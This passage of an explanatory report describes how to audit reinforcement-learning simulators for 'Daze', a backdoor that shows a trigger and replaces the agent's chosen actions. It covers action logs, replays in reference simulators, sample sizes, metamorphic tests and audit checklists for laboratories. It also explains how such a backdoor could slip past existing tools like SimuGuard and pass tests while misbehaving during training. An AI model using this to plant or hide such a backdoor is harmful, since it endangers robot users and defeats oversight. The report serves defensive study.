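If the simulator runs as a cloud service, the user may be unable to compute its hash. The provider could supply one, but the user would have to trust that the provider's machines were running the matching file. The action log is then the most useful part of the record, because the user can create it without the provider's help.

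The training program should write this log, recording each action before sending it to the simulator. If the simulator kept the log, it could hide the mismatch by recording the action it executed instead of the one the agent chose. The log should cover the whole run, since a sample could miss the few altered steps.

Storage is not a serious obstacle to recording runs for most of the tasks on which Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze. For Half Cheetah, the actions and observations of a two-million-step run take up 184 megabytes at four bytes per number. For Intersection, storing each new depth image once, at one byte per pixel, would take about 14 gigabytes. Repeating a single step from the middle of an episode would also require the simulator's full internal state, which the observations may not contain.

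Repeating the run in the same simulator is not enough to expose a backdoor. With the same seeds and actions, a malicious simulator could show the trigger at the same steps and replace the same actions, so the two runs would match. In the corridor, the log might show that the agent chose "forward" in cell 4 and stayed there. The malicious simulator would repeat this result, whereas a correct one would move the agent to cell 5.

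## Auditing what a simulator does

To find out what a simulator does, an auditor needs something to compare it with, such as its source code, a second simulator or the laws of physics. Rathbun and colleagues see no existing defence that applies directly to Daze, and they consider simulators with readable code safer but still not safe. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a simulator that contains a reward-free backdoor. Researchers have tried some auditing methods on simulators with accidental bugs, and the rest are only proposals.

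### Reading the code

Rathbun and colleagues did not test whether a reviewer would find Daze in a simulator's code. A physics engine is too large to read in full before every project. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) puts the size of these engines at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

However, the published version of Daze is a wrapper around the engine, so a reviewer can start by tracing a single action from the function that receives it to the one that advances the physics. Code along the way is suspicious if it replaces the action, returns a state without advancing the physics, or compares the action with a fixed value. The first two can be legitimate, since some users want noisy actions and a program that simulates a slow sensor may return the same state twice. But there is little legitimate reason to compare an action with anything except the limits of the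 permitted range.

Code review is much weaker if part of the simulator comes only as a compiled program, or if the malicious part is somewhere nobody looks, as it was in XZ's test files. It also covers only the version that the reviewer read.

The user can check the same path while the simulator runs by recording each action as it leaves the policy and again as it reaches the engine. For Half Cheetah, the six torques should be identical in both records. Under Daze, they would differ on almost every dazed step, and when the simulator repeated a state, no action would reach the engine. This check is a proposal, but an existing tool could do part of the recording. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SimuGuard, which audits robot benchmarks by recording the engine's controls before every physics step and the positions, speeds and contacts after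 it.

SimuGuard's recording added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to each physics step in one simulator. At that rate, ten million steps would take an extra 21 to 32 hours. Recording only the controls should add much less time.

SimuGuard would probably miss Daze. It replays the controls it recorded at the engine, and in a Daze simulator those are already the replacement actions, so the replay would match. An audit for a backdoor has to start from the action the policy chose. Comparing that action with the control recorded at the engine still cannot detect tampering inside the engine, which happens after the control is recorded.

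### Replaying the log in a reference simulator

An auditor can also check the engine against a reference simulator. The auditor sets the reference simulator to a logged state, applies the logged action and compares the result with the next logged state. Using this comparison to detect backdoors is also only a proposal.

A different physics engine is usually a poor reference. Xiao and colleagues decided against comparing engines with one another, because engines model the same physical process differently and solve the equations by different methods. Even untampered engines can produce very different results. Zhou and colleagues placed a simulated can in a basket at 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present. PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, threw the can out in 91 per cent of cases under the benchmark's settings, and MuJoCo did so in 5 per cent.

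They traced the problem to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. It caused the engine to register an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall when they were not touching, then push them apart within a single step. In one episode the can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller threshold than the benchmark's version, so two releases of the same untampered engine can also produce different results.

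The best reference is therefore the same version of the same engine, obtained from an independent source, with a plain environment layer that the user wrote. This works if the malicious code is in a wrapper. If the engine's developer is the attacker, an independent copy contains the same backdoor, and there may be no trusted reference.

A user with a good reference often shouldn't train in the untrusted simulator. But the reference may run only one copy at a time, while training needs thousands. The reference can still be used for an audit, which can take far fewer steps than training.

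### How many steps to check

The calculations in this section are illustrations based on the published attack settings, and Rathbun and colleagues did not make them. If a share p of all steps is altered, the chance that n independently chosen steps include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

On Hopper, 0.3 per cent of steps were dazed, so the auditor needs to check 998 steps. The auditor can also count the steps on which the trigger appeared, another 1 per cent, as altered, because on each of them the simulator either repeats the state or executes a random action. With 1.3 per cent of steps altered, checking 229 is enough.

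These steps have to come from random places in the log, because dazed steps occur in runs. If every run on Hopper lasted eight steps, a new run would begin about every 2,670 steps, and a block of 998 consecutive steps would have only a 31 per cent chance of including any dazed steps. The sample should also cover the whole of training, because a trained agent seldom ignores the trigger and so the last part of the log contains few dazed steps.

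An auditor who acts at random avoids this decline, because random choices never improve. Take a game with six actions, a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent and a daze of eight steps. A trigger appears after about 333 ordinary steps on average. The auditor ignores it five times in six, and each of the eight random actions that follow differs from the auditor's choice five times in six:

5/6 × 8 × 5/6 ≈ 5.6 mismatches in about 340 steps, or 1.6 per cent.

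At that rate, 183 independently chosen steps are enough. An auditor who plays on from the start needs about 1,000 steps for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the first trigger. Most simulators can run that many in seconds or minutes. The real number may be higher because some mismatches have no detectable effect. For example, a character in mid-jump may move the same way whichever button the player presses.

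The sample size in the formula does not depend on the length of the log, so a thousand random steps are as informative about a log of two billion steps as about one of two million. Rathbun and colleagues point out that users often run hundreds or thousands of simulations in parallel, and that this much data makes it difficult to scan for malicious behaviour. That is true for a person watching the screens, but not for random sampling. The harder problem is telling an altered step from an unaltered one that the reference fails to reproduce.

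### When honest replays disagree

Exact replay is possible under good conditions. SimuGuard reproduced every recorded episode bit for bit, but Zhou and colleagues had to start each replay from the beginning of the episode because PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects touch. Episodes resumed from the middle drifted by millimetres to centimetres. They also had to record values that the benchmark's code changed between physics steps.

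Whether a simulation can be replayed exactly also depends on the hardware. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, from the documentation of a widely used robot-training framework, guarantees identical results for rigid and jointed bodies on the same hardware and software version. Results can vary on other hardware, and the guarantee doesn't cover cloth and soft bodies. Simulators that run many copies on a graphics processor are even harder to replay. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that the processor may perform operations in a different order each time, even with a fixed seed. That changes the last digits of some numbers, and the differences grow over thousands of steps. *GPUSimBench* (2026) measured this effect across several simulators and found four patterns of randomness.

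Contact between objects can make the problem severe. *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage* (2026) replayed one scripted robot demonstration 1,000 times with the same seed and compared the event records. When contact forces moved the objects, 99.3 per cent of the records differed from the most common one. When a motion-capture mechanism moved them instead, all 1,000 records were identical.

An auditor can limit the drift by resetting the reference to the logged state before every step, then allowing a small tolerance. Even so, the audit will flag some honest steps and miss some altered ones. If it flags 1 per cent of honest steps, a sample of 1,000 steps would produce about 10 flags for an honest simulator and about 23 for one that alters 1.3 per cent of steps. The auditor can tell the two apart only if they already know how often honest steps are flagged, and measuring that requires an honest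 simulator on similar hardware.

How a disagreement develops can help distinguish tampering from rounding error. Rounding errors start in the last digits and grow, while a replaced action usually changes the movement at once. A single wrong torque may move a heavy robot by less than the tolerance, but a run of 8 or 16 is harder to miss. This check isn't enough on its own, because an untampered engine made the can shoot out of the basket within one step.

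### Repeated states and altered images

Some of Daze's traces, such as the repeated state after an obeyed trigger, are visible without a reference simulator. In a Half Cheetah log, the repeated state appears as two successive rows with the same 17 positions and velocities. A moving body almost never repeats exactly the same values one step later, so a short program could search a whole log for such pairs. Where the agent picks from a list of actions, every obeyed trigger leaves such a pair. The search is less useful for a robot that is standing still, because a noiseless simulated camera will produce identical images even without a backdoor.

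The auditor can also use a trusted renderer to redraw the scene from the logged positions of all objects, then compare the result with the image the agent received. The auditor should look for the largest difference in any small region rather than compare average brightness, because a 6×6 patch covers only half a per cent of an 84×84-pixel image. For the crossing robot, this check would reveal a plus-shaped object that was missing from the log. If the log did include the object, the auditor could ask why it was at a road junction.

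No one has tried either check on Daze. Redrawing works best for depth images and simple games, because two renderers may treat light, shadow and texture differently. Redrawing also requires the true positions, which the simulator itself supplies.

### Switching off the randomness

One proposal to prevent domain randomisation from masking Daze is to switch off all randomness inside the simulator and add it from outside. The user's own program can draw the robot's mass and the floor's friction at the start of each episode and pass them to the simulator as settings. It can also add noise to the images it receives from the simulator and to the actions before it sends them. Because the program records every random draw, the auditor knows which changes the user asked for.

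With its own randomness turned off, a simulator should always give the same result for the same state and action. An auditor can test this by replaying a sequence of actions, first with the same random seed and then with different ones. If the results match only when the seed is the same, the simulator may still be making hidden random choices that repeat with the seed.

This requires some programming, and training will run more slowly if the simulator had an efficient built-in version. Some tasks also have randomness that is hard to move. In Intersection, for example, the user would have to take over control of the second robot. Graphics processors add small variations that no setting removes.

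If the user cannot switch the randomness off, the auditor can look for a pattern in it. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that find correlations between triggered states, dazed states and the target action, and warn that a low rate of false alarms will be hard to achieve. Suppose the auditor acts at random in the six-action game and collects 36 images with the same odd patch, which takes about 12,000 steps. Under Daze, control fails after about 30 of them and stays normal after about 6, and in all 6 the auditor had chosen the same action. Ordinary randomisation should not depend on the auditor's action, so it would produce such a clean split less than once in 300,000 attempts, even allowing for six possible target actions. The test assumes that the auditor can recognise the patch as the same pattern each time.

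A malicious simulator might behave well in any test that an auditor runs in a separate session and misbehave only during training. Replaying the log of the actual training run avoids this problem, provided that the user's own program wrote the log.

A customer of a cloud simulator might ask for a stronger audit, similar to one that *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes for companies that fine-tune language models for clients. The company seals a record of each training step, and a public source of random numbers then determines which steps an auditor replays. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the sealed records exactly, and making the training repeatable made it take about 9 to 13 per cent longer. A similar scheme for simulators could prevent the provider from choosing which steps to show, but it would expose a backdoor only if the auditor replayed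 those steps with trusted code.

### Trying the policy in a second simulator

By itself, running the finished policy in another simulator reveals little about a backdoor, because the second simulator never shows the trigger and the policy behaves normally. An ordinary drop in performance is also hard to interpret, since a change to the simulator alone can change a policy's score. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the collision threshold in PhysX, the same policy went from 89 to 98 successes in 100 attempts on five container tasks. On 39 other tasks the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 attempts compared with 721.

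The test becomes more useful if the auditor uses suspicious images from the training log. The auditor can paste the odd patch from those images into the second simulator's images to see whether the policy acts on it. Any loss of reward would be visible because the second simulator carries out the target action.

With more compute, the auditor can train a second policy in the reference simulator and give both policies the same logged observations. They will disagree in many places, because separate training runs produce different policies. But if the first policy keeps choosing full speed when a plus sign is in view and the second does not, the auditor has found both the trigger and the target action. Nobody has tested this method against Daze, and it cannot find a trigger that is missing from the log.

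### Tests and rules designed to find mistakes

Software engineers' methods for testing physics engines are all designed to find accidental faults. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and checking for failures. PHYFU, a fuzzing program by Xiao and colleagues, changes the starting positions and speeds of objects and checks the results against physical principles. One of its rules is that two different starting states must not end in the same final state under the same forces. This rule holds only if the process is deterministic, frictionless and not chaotic.

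In 192 hours, PHYFU ran 80,000 inputs on four engines, including products from Google and NVIDIA, and flagged 5,932 as giving wrong results. One engine, Nimble, applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at once. Xiao and colleagues could not rule out that a few hundred of the 5,932 were false alarms, and they do not claim that testing can prove an engine correct.

PHYFU would be a poor detector of Daze, because a replaced action still produces a physically correct movement. The backdoor might cause some of PHYFU's checks to fail, but engines without a backdoor already fail on about 7 per cent of inputs, so a few more failures would not stand out.

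SimuGuard's detector flags objects that move faster after a contact than the robot or gravity could have moved them, so it would also tend to miss a robot that moves normally in the wrong direction. Anomalies can take a lot of work to check even in honest simulators. On two of the benchmarks SimuGuard examined, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real errors. In another benchmark, LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states had objects embedded in the floor or the table.

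Metamorphic testing suits the problem better. It checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, so it can test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) applies it to simulated autonomous systems. For Daze, a suitable rule would be that an action has the same effect in a given state whatever the agent did before. An auditor could bring the corridor agent to cell 4 twice, once after a "stay" at the lamp and once after a "forward" there, and choose "forward" from cell 4 each time. In a Daze simulator, the move may fail in the second run because the agent is dazed. Small violations of the rule are normal, since some physics engines start each calculation from the previous step's solution. The rule is only a proposal. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) describes existing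 work as isolated techniques that lack a comprehensive strategy for complex failures.

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have a different reason to examine simulators, because manufacturers want to use simulated tests as evidence of safety. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a proposal to the UN body that writes vehicle regulations, contains draft provisions for assessing how credible a manufacturer's virtual tests are. According to Siemens, the underlying framework assesses the models, the simulation environment and how the manufacturer manages both, with real-world performance as the standard. The EU's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems also require a credibility assessment of the virtual tools.

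IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021), an industry guide, similarly compares simulations with physical tests. All of this work focuses on error. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022), for instance, name inappropriate or inaccurate models as the threat to credibility.

A malicious simulator could pass such an assessment because the physical tests would not contain the trigger, and Daze's physics is accurate when the trigger is absent. The rules also concern the simulations a manufacturer presents as evidence, and the policy may have learned to drive in a different simulator. Still, a manufacturer that follows the rules will have the physical test data and controlled list of simulator versions needed to search for backdoors.

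### An order of work for a small laboratory

A small laboratory should start by reducing how much code it has to trust. The costs in both tables are rough estimates for a team that already has a working training program.

| Step | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose an engine with public source code, and write the environment layer and all randomisation in-house | Several days of programming | Malicious code in the engine, the renderer or a scripted asset |
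| 2. Record every action as it leaves the policy and as it reaches the engine | About a day to set up | Tampering inside the engine |
| 3. Search the training log for repeated states and for small patterns that appear in few images | A few hours | A trigger that looks like normal scenery |
| 4. Act at random for 10,000 steps with the simulator's randomness off, then repeat with another seed | Less than a day | A simulator that behaves well during tests |
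| 5. Try the policy on the real robot at low speed, behind a barrier | A day or more in the laboratory | A backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the trial |

If the laboratory has to use somebody else's environment, the first step is instead to read the code between the agent and the engine, which may take only an afternoon for a short wrapper. If the environment is a cloud service, steps 2 and 4 may be impossible, and the log becomes the main evidence.

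### An order of work for a maker of safety-critical robots

A company whose robots could injure people should do all of the above and also build a reference simulator, because the laboratory's checks leave most of the engine unexamined.

| Step | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the source code and a reproducible build, and hire outside reviewers to read every layer | Weeks of specialist time for each major version | Malicious code that the reviewers miss |
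| 2. Have a separate team build a reference simulator | Several months | A malicious engine that both simulators share |
| 3. Replay at least 1,000 random steps and several complete episodes from every training log | Days of computing and of examining flags | Changes smaller than the tolerance |
| 4. Train a second policy in the reference simulator and compare the two policies' actions | Roughly doubles the cost of training | Triggers that are missing from the log |
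| 5. Install an emergency stop that works independently of the policy | Extra sensors, engineering and certification | Harm that stopping the robot cannot prevent |

The last step is an emergency stop, which limits the damage from a backdoor that every audit missed. The stop should use its own sensor and a simple rule not learned in a simulator. On the crossing robot, a distance sensor that cuts power to the wheels could have prevented the collision even while the policy was commanding full speed, but such a stop would not have kept the Fetch robot's ball on its plate.
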